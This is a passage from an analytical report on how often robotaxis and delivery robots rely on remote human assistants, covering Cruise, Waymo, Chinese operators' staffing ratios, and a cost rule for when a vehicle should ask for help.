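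At any speed, 15 cars that each need assistance 2% of the time keep one assistant busy 30% of the time, and 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time keep the assistant busy 80% of the time. At 10 mph, those cars would open 30 to 50 sessions an hour, or one every 72 to 120 seconds.

Vogt's claim of deliberate overstaffing fits the 30% figure well but is hard to reconcile with 80%, because an assistant who is busy that much of the time has little room for a burst of requests. Either the true values were towards the low end, or the open sessions included much time when nobody was attending to them because the car was about to resolve the problem itself. Vogt's account suggests that at least some of the time was like this. If so, the 30 to 80% range overstates how much time assistants spent answering requests.

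But the assistants also monitored the fleet as a whole. Fortune (2024) describes hourly agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, who did this around the clock from cubicles with three screens each, and Cruise told the CPUC that its remote assistance team watched over the health of the fleet. Wolf and colleagues divide fleet oversight and help for single cars between different people.

The figures are consistent with each other, which makes them slightly more credible. If Cruise had claimed one assistant per 100 cars alongside the same 2 to 4%, each assistant would have averaged two to four simultaneous sessions.

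In September 2022, Vogt told Reuters that Cruise's cars in San Francisco relied on humans less than 1% of the time, according to Carrier Management (2022). Fourteen months later the figure was at least twice as high. The Hacker News comment does not mention the earlier figure. The driving may have become harder, since Cruise had described its early service area as a simple environment and then sought permission to run at all hours. Or Vogt may have counted only the time humans were paying attention in 2022 and all the time sessions were open in 2023.

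### How much weight the two accounts can bear

The best-supported fact is that Cruise's cars opened a remote assistance session every few miles. Two insiders gave a newspaper that figure, and the chief executive, who had every reason to deny it if it was false, then confirmed that it counted these sessions. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone because their interests were opposed.

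Nobody outside Cruise checked the 2 to 4% figure, the ratio of assistants to cars, or the claim that many sessions closed by themselves. Vogt was defending the company while its fleet was grounded, and 2 to 4% of the time sounds much smaller than a session every four miles, although both can describe the same service. Cruise's credibility was also poor that autumn. Brooks notes conflicting reports about whether the company had at first withheld part of a crash video from investigators.

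Cruise also did not define a session precisely. The percentage would depend on whether a session began when the car sent a request or when a person opened the video, and whether it ended when the person answered or once the car had moved off.

There was no second set of figures to compare, because Vogt had stepped down by 19 November and no Cruise car was on a US road at the end of the year. The comment also could not show how often other companies' cars requested help. Those companies still have not disclosed this, which helps explain why people still quote Cruise's numbers.

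### How often the cars needed the help they requested

Requests for remote assistance are a poor measure of how often cars need help if the software sends them as a precaution. Some evidence on whether it does had been public for three months when the Times article appeared. The California Public Utilities Commission held a hearing on 7 August 2023 about how driverless cars behaved around fire crews and police, and its *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records what Cruise told the commission.

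Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager for San Francisco, said that whenever the software detected an emergency vehicle, it automatically contacted remote assistance "out of an abundance of caution". A colleague, Prashanthi Rao Raman, said that the cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times in almost 2.1 million driverless miles between 1 January and 18 July, or about once every 12.5 miles. If each encounter opened one session and the cars opened a session every 4 to 5 miles overall, emergency scenes accounted for 32 to 40% of all sessions.

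Raman also said that the cars had navigated 98 to 99% of these scenes autonomously. Remote assistance resolved all but 17 of the others. By those figures, a car contacted a person about an emergency scene every 12.5 miles but needed help with one only every 625 to 1,250 miles.

This is the strongest support for Vogt's claim that frequent requests reflected caution, but it has weaknesses. Cruise evidently called an encounter autonomous even when the car had contacted a remote assistant, so the same event could count as autonomous driving in August and as a help session in November. Only Cruise judged which scenes had needed help. Waymo told the same hearing that its cars met active emergency vehicles about once every hundred miles, an eighth as often, so the two companies were probably counting different things. Emergency vehicles were also a special case, because the cars requested help under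 a fixed rule. Cruise gave no comparable success rate for sessions at construction sites or unidentified objects, where the software itself was uncertain.

At the hearing, San Francisco officials said that exchanges between cars and remote advisors took too long (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). When the city reviewed sample incidents, both Cruise and Waymo cited errors by their advisors. The city recorded stops lasting from minutes to hours, and the officials complained that Cruise did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted.

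The fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of interference by both companies' driverless cars. Cruise searched its records only for cars that field staff had to retrieve. It found two cases involving emergency crews and said that neither had impeded them. Its count would leave out a car that blocked a fire engine for two minutes before a remote assistant got it moving, although the fire department would consider that delay serious.

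Remote assistants also caused some stops. Cruise had 177 unexpected retrievals in the same period, one about every 11,500 miles. It attributed 30 of them, about 17%, to remote assistants who had told a car to make a safe stop too early, and Raman described these assistants as overly cautious. Better software would not have prevented those 30 retrievals, because the cars were following a person's instructions. Cruise's remedy was to improve the assistants' training and decision trees.

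### The argument over the word "driverless"

Brooks had taken almost forty rides in Cruise cars and believed that they were driving themselves. After reading the passage in the Times, he concluded that they were not, and Vogt's comment did not change his mind. In his January 2024 review, he refused to count San Francisco's robotaxis as the first driverless taxi service in a major US city because people intervened "a few percent of the time". He assumed the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise.

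Brooks's case rests partly on a misreading. He describes 1.5 people per car who "intercede remotely", although in the comment he reprints, Vogt said that the count included cleaners and mechanics. Brooks also writes that human drivers steered cars remotely, which Cruise denied and the Times had not shown. The rest is a disagreement about what "driverless" means. The SAE standard allows a driverless car to receive remote assistance, but Brooks wants the word to mean that no person takes any part in the driving, which is closer to what passengers probably thought they were getting.

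In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Cruise to Theranos, the blood-testing firm whose founder misled investors about what its machines could do. Marcus allowed that the cars might just be "super fussy and super careful", with interventions that hardly mattered, though many people who repeated the comparison left out this caveat. He doubted that explanation but thought nobody could judge without knowing what the remote workers were doing and why. The safety expert Missy Cummings told him that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving".

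Cruise's use of remote assistants was no secret. Vogt had told Reuters in 2022 that he saw no reason ever to remove them, and Cruise had described their screens and duties to the CPUC in August. But the company was not forthcoming about how often its cars used them, and the complaint is fair on that point. Cruise told people its cars relied on humans less than 1% of the time, and confirmed a session every few miles only after a leak.

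Marcus's second essay, *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, proposed the term "remotely-assisted driving" and made a stronger objection. Companies were comparing their cars' safety with that of human drivers, but nobody had published results for cars without remote help. Cruise had told the August hearing that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than people driving in comparable conditions, but that was the record of the cars and the assistants together. A pedestrian can use it to judge whether the service is dangerous, but it is the wrong record for predicting what the cars would do if the assistants were overwhelmed or the network failed.

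Marcus also predicted that the industry would probably look like an "epic fail" within a few years. Waymo's expansion has gone against that forecast.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who often criticizes the industry, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that Cruise's frequent requests for help should never have been a scandal. Software trained on examples will sometimes encounter situations unlike any of them, and a car that fails to detect this is far more dangerous than one that requests help too often. An unnecessary request takes up staff time and may delay a trip. Koopman warns that measuring how often cars request help makes them less safe if managers then press engineers to lower the number.

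Cruise is still open to some criticism. Koopman thinks that anyone whose input can make a robotaxi move is in practice a driver. He cites a Waymo assistant in San Francisco who told a car that a red light was green. The car then entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle. Cautious software also needs more people on call when many cars get into difficulty at once.

Koopman is right about the figure that caused the dispute. A session every 4 to 5 miles could come from overly cautious software that made good decisions or from poor software that could not manage without help, and the rate alone does not show which. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, nevertheless calls the human intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars and expects it to decide the industry's future. The two positions are compatible if "intervention" means that a person changed what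 the car would have done. Cruise's figure of 1 to 2% of emergency scenes came close to measuring that, but its session rate did not.

### Whether less help would have saved money

Vogt also wrote that, with cars receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", especially as it was useful to have people review some situations.

Marcus had argued the opposite, that no service could make a profit if it needed remote operators anywhere near as often as the Times reported. At Cruise's ratio of one assistant to every 15 to 20 cars, and assuming for illustration that an assistant costs $30 an hour, remote help would cost $1.50 to $2 per car for each hour of driving. Halving the help would save at most $1 per car per hour, while replacing a taxi driver on the same pay saves $30. For 400 cars running day and night, the assistants would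 cost about $7 million a year in total. By Brooks's account, General Motors put $1.9 billion into Cruise in 2023, so the company's losses had other causes.

The 1.5 workers per car are a larger expense, and Marcus took them as evidence that Cruise was losing money rather than saving it. The ratio alone does not show that, because a taxi running day and night would need more than four drivers. But it does support Vogt's remark, since any large saving in labour had to come from the roughly 500 people doing other work.

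Vogt's own account of staffing strengthens the point. If Cruise chose the number of assistants to handle bursts of requests, reducing the average amount of help would not have let it cut many of them. To do that, it would have had to make the bursts smaller.

However, the calculation covers only what Cruise paid. At 2 to 4%, a fleet of 400 cars on the road has 8 to 16 sessions open at any moment, and a fleet of 10,000 has 200 to 400. Some of those cars are stopped in a lane while they wait. In 2022, when the figure was still "less than 1 percent", Carrier Management's report objected that even a small share adds up to a lot of time stopped on the road if the fleet is large enough. The delay falls on the drivers behind the cars, so it gives a company much less reason than a wage bill would to reduce the help its cars need.

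## Staffing figures published since 2023 for robotaxis and delivery robots

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* called the number an important clue to how often the cars need human help. Waymo had until then kept its figures on this subject confidential.

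In its letter to Senator Markey, sent the same day, Waymo listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among the information it could not release. The letter also gives the 70 assistants and the 3,000 vehicles, so it indirectly discloses the overall ratio. Waymo was presumably withholding the breakdown by city, task or hour.

### What 70 assistants can cover

The fleet has 43 vehicles for each assistant. But a car that is charging or parked in a depot does not usually need advice about traffic, so the number of cars on the road matters more. The fleet drives four million miles a week, which is about 23,800 miles in an average hour. The number of cars needed to cover that distance depends on their average speed, which Waymo did not give.

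| Assumed average speed | Cars on the road, on average | Cars on the road per assistant | Daily driving per fleet car | Most driving time assistants could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 | 19 hours | 2.9% |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 | 12.7 hours | 4.4% |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 | 9.5 hours | 5.9% |

The first row is unlikely because it leaves each car only five hours a day for charging, cleaning and quiet periods. About 20 cars per assistant is more realistic than 43. The ratio also varies through the day unless the number of assistants follows demand exactly. Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing by city and time of day, but "approximately 70" could be a steady level or an average.

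Staff time per mile is a better measure because it doesn't require guessing the cars' speed. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff time totals 42.3 million seconds a week. Over four million miles, that is about 10.6 seconds per mile, or 106 seconds per ride. Both figures are upper limits, because the cars drove somewhat more than four million miles and the assistants must have spent part of their time waiting for requests. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which does more than answer cars' requests.

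Waymo employs several times as many people in this work as are on duty at any one time. Typical shifts last nine hours, such as 5 am to 2 pm, according to the letter. Filling 70 posts day and night takes about 290 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

The website Human Progress presented the count as "hard data" against the belief that robotaxis are just remote-controlled cars. It is right about that, because 70 people steering 1,200 or more moving cars would each have to drive at least 17 at once. The website also concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. That may be true, but the headcount does not establish it, because it limits how much time people can spend on the cars, not how many requests the cars send.

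### Why the headcount does not show that Waymo's cars need less help

Cruise's figures from 2023 give almost the same number of seconds of remote assistance per mile. Its cars received assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At 10 mph, a car takes six minutes to drive a mile, and 3% of six minutes is 10.8 seconds.

Cruise's percentage and Waymo's 10.6 seconds per mile measure different things, so they do not show that Waymo's cars in 2026 needed as much help as Cruise's had. Cruise's percentage covers the time when a session was open, including sessions that closed before anyone answered. Waymo's figure covers all the time its assistants were on duty, busy or not. If they were busy 30% of the time, each mile received about three seconds of human attention.

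It is fairer to compare time on duty at both companies. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If its cars averaged 10 mph, that is 18 to 24 seconds of staff time per mile, around twice Waymo's figure. At 15 mph, it is 12 to 16 seconds, which removes much of the difference. Waymo therefore probably used less staff time per mile than Cruise, but the size of the gap depends on Cruise's average speed, which the company did not publish.

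Even a large gap in staffing could have several explanations. Cruise's chief executive said the company had more assistants than its small fleet needed, and a bigger fleet can keep each assistant busier without making cars wait longer. A company can also employ fewer assistants by letting cars wait longer for an answer. Requests that a car resolves by itself take no staff time.

With 10.6 seconds of assistant time per mile, Waymo's 70 people could answer one request for every mile driven if each answer takes 10 seconds, one every 2.8 miles if it takes 30 seconds, and one every 5.7 miles if it takes a minute. Cruise's cars opened a session every 4 to 5 miles, so Waymo's assistants could be answering requests more often than Cruise's did, or far less often.

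Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile and that staffing would change accordingly. The company is the only source for this, and it did not give the starting or current rate.

The February count was soon out of date. By October, Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to Herger. At the February ratio, they would need 93 to 105 assistants on duty, and the 20,000 vehicles planned for the end of 2027 would need about 470. No newer count of assistants seems to be public. The fleet size is also uncertain. Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service, so Bloomberg estimated them city by city. If the four million monthly trips in that headline are roughly right, Waymo was giving more than twice as many rides a week as in February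 with a fleet at most 50% larger, and a ratio of cars to assistants would miss most of that extra work.

### Seven refusals and the reasons for them

Markey had asked the seven companies for the missing request rate in his letters. He wanted to know how often vehicles opened remote sessions, per mile or per trip, and what share of the sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. No company gave either figure. He also asked how many assistants worked at each centre. Waymo gave its worldwide total and the rough split between countries, May Mobility wrote that it had "a relatively small number", and the others gave no count.

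Trade secrecy was the most common reason for withholding the rate. Waymo argued that disclosing it would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and expansion plans. Tesla omitted the question from its reply and wrote at the end that answering some of Markey's inquiries would expose trade secrets. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality. Interiano, replying for Aurora, said only that the frequency varies and that the company was confident in its approach. Zoox wrote that its cars notify an assistant when they need input but did not say how often.

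The argument for secrecy has some merit, since a detailed breakdown could show rivals which situations Waymo's software still handles poorly. It is much weaker for a single yearly average across the whole fleet. Cruise released such an average in 2023, and two Chinese companies have made their staffing ratios public.

May Mobility objected for a different reason, writing that its rate changes continually as the technology improves and that companies do not measure such rates in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". The Cruise dispute supports this, because readers mistook sessions for interventions and mechanics for remote drivers. But a shared definition, which a regulator could write, would solve the problem. The risk of confusion is a reason to publish the rate with an explanation of what it counts.

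Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests "is not material" to understanding how well its software performs, since the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. This is a fair criticism of the part of Markey's question that asked for the raw number. But Markey also asked how many sessions changed what the vehicle was going to do, which excludes precautionary requests and those the car resolved alone, and Waymo withheld both figures.

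In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped cars around unusual static obstacles. After improvements to lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share fell to about 6%. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear how much the overall need for help changed. The total would have fallen by 89% if every other kind of request stayed as frequent as before, but it could also have stayed the same if those requests became about nine times as common.

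Staff-performance records could supply much of the missing data. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, and Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Waymo's average handling time and the share of time its assistants are busy would be enough to calculate the rate at which the 70 assistants answer requests.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected that companies that make bold safety claims owe the public an account of how much their vehicles rely on human guidance, and that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. The first point is sound, but the second goes too far, since cautious software can also produce a high rate of requests for help. However, the public cannot tell caution from weak software without the second figure Markey requested, so the refusal leaves his suspicion unresolved.

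### Tesla's staff inside and outside the car

Markey's office called Tesla's silence "especially concerning". Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars. The office also accused Tesla of having misled buyers by using the name "Full Self-Driving" for a system that a person must constantly supervise.

Tesla named its two remote centres, in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, but gave no headcount for either. Its March letter describes the Palo Alto staff as an added layer of redundancy for the Austin service. This suggests that the Austin centre handled most requests at the time, though Tesla did not say how the work was divided.

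A count of Tesla's remote staff would have left out some of the people supervising its cars. When the Austin service opened in June 2025, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the ride, and Tesla later began to run some cars without one. A fleet of 420 cars with an employee in each needs 420 monitors on the road at once, but would need only about 10 remote assistants at Waymo's February ratio.

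Onboard monitors also make remote assistance figures harder to interpret. A monitor can deal with a confused passenger or a badly closed door without remote help, so a fleet may need more remote help per mile after the monitors leave. A rate measured with monitors aboard would then understate how much remote help the cars need without them.

Tesla's fleet has grown so fast that an old staffing ratio is not much use. Texas had 420 autonomous Teslas registered on 3 September 2026, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* ("Is Tesla the robotaxi's saviour?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. By mid-November there were more than 1,500.

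### Required and reported ratios in China

China went further than the United States by setting a minimum ratio of remote staff to vehicles. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let a fully autonomous taxi run without a safety officer on board if the city government approved and the taxi stayed in a designated area. The operator then had to provide at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles ("no less than 1:3"). Local authorities could set stricter requirements.

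Read literally, the guidelines required most robotaxis to carry a safety officer. The requirement applied to "highly" autonomous vehicles, and the national standard that the guidelines follow puts Level 4 cars in that group, not among "fully" autonomous vehicles. Chinese cities have nevertheless approved Level 4 robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, so local approval evidently mattered more than the category.

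The safety officers required by the ministry also had a different job from Waymo's assistants. They had to be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, which means each officer had to monitor all three cars. The difference between the ministry's 1:3 ratio and Waymo's 1:43 therefore does not measure progress on a single task.

Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened, and attributes the original rule partly to fears for the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. If those fears did shape the rule, the ministry's number is poor evidence of how many people a safe service needs. The companies' figures also suggest that the rule has loosened in practice. In 2024, the first full year after the guidelines appeared, WeRide had one remote assistant for every 10 vehicles, well below the minimum. Either the authorities were allowing exceptions by then, or WeRide was counting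 assistants separately from the safety officers.

By March 2026, WeRide had one remote assistant for every 40 robotaxis, its chief executive, Tony Han, said on an earnings call (WeRide, 2026). The company then had 1,125 robotaxis worldwide, more than 800 of them in China. That fleet would need about 28 assistants at the new ratio, compared with about 113 at the old ratio of 1:10. Han said the change had made labour cost "marginal".

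The arithmetic supports Han on cost, but later gains will matter less. Going from one assistant per 10 cars to one per 40 reduced the number of assistants per 100 cars from 10 to 2.5, a drop of 7.5. Going from one per 40 to one per 100 would remove only another 1.5.

Pony.ai gave its staffing ratio to the Chinese media outlet 定焦One, whose article Huxiu republished. At the end of 2025, when its cars in Guangzhou first covered their own operating costs, it had one remote assistant for about every 20 robotaxis. Pony.ai said that by September 2026 it was technically capable of 1:30. The summary above the article presents this as an improvement already made, although Pony.ai claimed only the technical capability. A fleet of 2,000 would need 100 assistants at the first ratio and 67 at the second.

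In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said the ratio of vehicles to staff had "improved significantly" for both the remote and the ground teams, but gave no numbers in the prepared remarks. Ground staff are an important part of the total because they charge, clean and rescue the cars. Pony.ai told 定焦One that one ground worker can charge, clean and check dozens of vehicles in an hour.

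Rides per vehicle make the ratios easier to compare. WeRide averaged 15 rides per car a day over the six months before its call, and Pony.ai completed 23 per car a day in Shenzhen in the month to the end of February. If each company fills its remote posts day and night and its ratio covers the whole fleet, remote staff's time on duty per ride is as follows.

| Fleet | Vehicles per assistant | Rides per vehicle per day | Assistant time available per ride |
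|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 19 | 106 seconds |
| WeRide, March 2026 | 40 | 15 | 144 seconds |
| Pony.ai, end of 2025 | 20 | 23 | 188 seconds |
| Pony.ai, stated capability | 30 | 23 | 125 seconds |

WeRide's assistants had about a third more time for each ride than Waymo's, despite similar ratios (1:40 and 1:43), because WeRide's cars were less busy. The Pony.ai rows are rougher than the others because they combine a ratio from Guangzhou with trips from Shenzhen. All the Chinese figures also depend on what "ratio" means. Han did not define the term, and if WeRide divided its fleet by all the assistants it employs rather than those on duty, each assistant on duty would be covering nearly 170 cars.

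The two companies gave these numbers to show investors and the press that their costs were falling. The WeRide figure is somewhat more credible because lying to investors about its operations is a legal risk for a listed company. But both companies had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering definition, and neither published a request rate with its ratio.

Pony.ai executive Wang Haojun told Longport that fleet size and the remote assistance ratio are better measures than miles per intervention. Miles per intervention is common for cars with a driver on board, but Wang considers it irrelevant at Level 4 because there is no driver to intervene. That argument holds for interventions by a driver in the car, but remote assistants still change what driverless cars do, and someone could count those changes. The ratio also reflects management decisions as well as the technology. A company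 can raise it by improving the software, by making cars wait, or by sending a ground crew to cars that an assistant might have freed.

Accounts also differ on what the Chinese assistants do. In its letter to Markey, Waymo contrasts itself with "other U.S. and Chinese companies" on the use of remote driving. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said that the company's assistants give only high-level guidance and do not control the car, so a wrong input or a network delay cannot cause an accident. That claim is stronger than the design supports, since a car may still follow wrong advice about a traffic rule. Job titles do not clarify the role either, since the 定焦One article calls the same Pony.ai workers both "remote assistants" and "remote safety officers".

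No comparable recent ratio seems to be public for Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest of the three Chinese services. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Apollo Go's weekly orders peaked above 350,000 in March 2026. On 31 March, a system failure stalled nearly 100 of its cars at once in Wuhan. Two weeks later, three ministries ordered the whole industry to improve its safety oversight.

An average staffing ratio can be inadequate when many cars fail at once, as they did in Wuhan. A company with one assistant for every 20 cars has five for 100 cars, so if all 100 stall together, each assistant has 20 passengers or blocked lanes to deal with. The ministry's minimum would have provided at least 33 assistants. Even they could have done little if the failure also stopped the cars from receiving guidance.

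### Delivery vans and pavement robots

Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless parcel-delivery vans, has the largest driverless fleet with a published staffing ratio. Its chief executive, Yu Enyuan, told 定焦One in an article on Huxiu that the company runs about 27,000 vans with roughly one person for every 50. He said that reaching more than 100 vans per person within a few years would be close to ideal.

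At 1:50, the fleet needs 540 people. Yu used the broad term "people-to-vehicle ratio", and it is unclear whether the 540 are all remote staff or include the crews who charge and repair the vans, and whether they are all on duty at once. If 540 were the entire remote workforce, only about 130 would be on duty at any moment, each responsible for about 210 vans. The ratio could therefore be slightly better than Waymo's or nearly five times better.

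A van without passengers is easier to support in some ways, because nobody inside needs reassurance or can leave a door open, and a late parcel matters less than a late passenger. But Yu also said that once a city has more than a thousand vans running around the clock, safety situations arise that the company never encountered with a small fleet. Neolix has nearly 2,000 vans in Qingdao, where there are about as many orders at night as during the day. Yu said the team still put most of its effort into driving technology when it had hundreds or thousands of vehicles, but charging, repairs and safety management became much more work when the whole fleet reached ten thousand or more.

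Pavement robots, such as those of Starship Technologies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, differ from vans and taxis mainly in speed. During a delay of 300 milliseconds, a robot at a walking pace of 3 mph moves about 40 centimetres, while a car at 30 mph moves four metres. The robot can also stop almost at once, and because it is slow and light, it does much less damage if it hits something. Remote driving, which most robotaxi companies avoid, is therefore much more reasonable on a pavement.

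The advantage shrinks at a road crossing, where the traffic around the robot is faster. At 3 mph, a robot needs about nine seconds to cross a street 12 metres wide. If the connection fails halfway and the robot stops, it is left in front of cars and a remote driver cannot move it. The robot must be able to finish the crossing by itself, or at least decide whether continuing is safer than stopping.

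Slow travel also makes each mile of remote driving expensive. A robot moving at 3 mph takes 20 minutes to cover a mile, and an operator steering it can do nothing else during that time. The share of time that robots spend under remote driving therefore limits how many one person can handle. The last column of this table assumes pay of $30 an hour, for illustration.

| Share of time under remote driving | Most robots per operator | Operator time per mile | Operator pay per mile |
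|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 minutes | $10.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 minutes | $1.00 |
| 3% | 33 | 36 seconds | $0.30 |
| 1% | 100 | 12 seconds | $0.10 |

These figures are best cases in which the operator is never idle and no two robots need help at once. The return trip to the restaurant or shop adds to the cost of each delivery. A company that drives its robots remotely for the whole trip can therefore make money only if labour is very cheap or trips are very short. Most of the saving comes from the first reductions in remote driving. Cutting it from 100% of the trip to 10% saves $9 a mile, and cutting it from 3% to 1% saves 20 cents a mile.

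The last row also shows that the percentage of time a vehicle drives itself can be misleading when comparing different kinds of vehicle. A pavement robot that drives itself 99% of the time still uses 12 seconds of an operator's time per mile, more than the 10.6 seconds that Waymo's assistants had available. The robot takes much longer to cover a mile, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean it is less capable.

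A robot's autonomy percentage also depends on whether the company measures time or distance. One per cent of a mile is 16 metres, roughly the width of one street. If an operator watches a robot wait at the kerb for a minute during a one-mile trip and then drives it across the street, the robot has still covered 99% of the distance by itself. But the operator has spent 72 seconds on it, nearly 6% of the trip time. One person could therefore handle at most 17 such robots, although "99% autonomous" suggests 100.

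## When a car should ask: the decision rule and signs that fleets learn it

A remote centre's workload depends on how uncertain a vehicle's software must be before it asks for help. With a very low threshold, assistants spend most of their time confirming what the car was about to do anyway, while a high threshold leaves cars to make more mistakes on their own. A simple rule that weighs those mistakes against unnecessary requests gives the best threshold, and researchers have built robots that learn it approximately. It is much harder to tell whether commercial fleets do the same.

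### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the vehicle makes a mistake if it acts alone, and q the chance of a mistake after a person has answered. Let C be the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected cost of pC. Asking costs c every time and still leaves an expected cost of qC. The vehicle should therefore ask when pC is greater than c + qC, or

(p − q)C > c

Dividing this by C shows that the vehicle should ask when p is greater than q + c/C, a threshold that expresses the autonomy boundary as a number.

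These illustrative figures apply the rule to the car at the misplaced traffic cones. The software has a 5% chance of picking the closed lane, and assistants get such scenes wrong 1% of the time. A wrong choice leaves the car stuck, and the field crew, refund and delay cost $200. A request takes half a minute, which costs 25 cents of the assistant's time at $30 an hour and 75 cents in delay to the passenger and the drivers behind, so c, the cost of a request, is $1. On average, acting alone costs $10 (5% of $200) and asking costs $3 ($1 plus 1% of $200), so the car should ask.

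If a queue adds ten minutes to the wait, the extra delay costs $15 at the same rate of $1.50 a minute, and c rises to $16. Asking then costs $18 on average, so the car should take the lane it thinks is open. If instead there is no queue but assistants are wrong 6% of the time, asking costs $13 on average. The assistant is then more likely to be wrong than the software, so the car should not ask even if help is free.

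| Situation | C | c | q | Ask when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $200 | $1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Ten-minute queue | $200 | $16 | 1% | 9% |
| Unreliable answers | $200 | $1 | 6% | 6.5% |
| Queue and unreliable answers | $200 | $16 | 6% | 14% |
| Possible serious injury, ten-minute queue | $1 million | $16 | 1% | just over 1% |

The last row shows that a queue should hardly affect the threshold when a mistake could injure someone. Ten minutes of waiting raises the threshold by 7.5 percentage points when a mistake costs $200, but by only 0.0015 points when it costs $1 million. A fleet that made all its cars less likely to request help at busy times would be applying the rule wrongly.

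A car can also give up the manoeuvre. If p and q are both 1% and a mistake costs $1 million, acting and asking each have an expected cost of at least $10,000, far more than a detour or a retrieval crew. Under a full version of the rule, the car chooses whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost.

The cost of asking also depends on where the car waits. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused trouble. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In another, a food-delivery robot hesitated while crossing a street and held up a fire crew. The reports show how widely c varies, but not how often such stops happen, because the researchers looked for stops that went wrong. Waiting half a minute costs very little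 at the kerb, but in front of a fire engine it could cost more than the mistake the car was trying to avoid. Vogt's remark that Cruise would save little by further reducing help accounts for the 25 cents of staff time in the example but not the 75 cents of delay.

Sending the request early reduces the time a car spends stopped and can save staff time. A car approaching the cones at 20 mph from 100 metres away reaches them in about 11 seconds. If an answer takes 20 seconds, asking at that distance instead of after stopping cuts the time spent stopped from 20 seconds to 9. If the software works out the answer on the way and closes the request before anyone opens it, the request uses no staff time. These savings make c so low that the rule favours asking even when p is very small, which fits Waymo's practice of sending requests even when the software could confidently proceed. The savings disappear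 if the remote centre can't sort requests by urgency and precautionary ones delay more urgent ones from other cars.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier may decline to label an input, such as a smudged character, and leave it to a person. Researchers call this the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for using this option and showed how the error rate and the reject rate depend on each other.

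*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in its modern form. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the classifier should reject an input when its most likely label has probability 1 − c or less. Since p is one minus that probability, the classifier should reject when p is at least c. Apart from ties, this is the cost rule with C = 1 and q = 0. The paper also lets c vary between inputs, as a car would need when it might stop either at a kerb or in front of a fire engine.

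The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the penalty for declining to answer must be higher than for a correct answer and lower than for a mistake. Even then, the penalty can be too high for declining to be useful. A car choosing between two lanes can pick the one more likely to be right and be wrong at most half the time, so it should never ask for help if the penalty for asking is more than half the penalty for a mistake.

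Under Chow's trade-off, a company using the same software can lower the threshold for asking, which reduces its cars' mistakes but increases requests, or raise it, which does the opposite. A falling request rate is therefore evidence of better software only if mistakes did not increase.

Chow's rule assumes the person is always right. Later work on "learning to defer" drops this assumption, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's problem as a special case of learning to defer. Once q can vary, the software must predict which scenes people also get wrong. In heavy smoke, for example, both the car and an assistant watching its video may be unable to see the road. A trigger that measures only the car's uncertainty would still send the request, although the answer would help little.

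Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for the queue of cases waiting for a human. They study social media platforms, where software decides which posts to keep, remove or send to human reviewers. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Lykouris and Weng send a post to a reviewer only when the expected loss from trusting the software exceeds the delay that one more post would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds instead. Lykouris and Weng prove that the excess loss under their rule grows at most with the square root of the time a post stays in view. It can grow in direct proportion to that time when a platform relies only on software or only on people.

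This supports raising the threshold for asking when assistants are busy, but a post is easier to queue than a car because it doesn't block a street while it waits. The model also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

Lykouris and Weng also note that the software gets human labels only for the posts it sends to people, so it can stay wrong about a type of post it never sends. They propose sending a few posts mainly to learn from the answers, with no more than one of these waiting at a time. For vehicles, this adds a term v to the rule, representing the value of an answer to later decisions, so a car should ask when (p − q)C + v is greater than c. In a fleet of thousands, v could be large for a new kind of road sign, because a single answer might improve every car.

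### Robots that learn how much help they need

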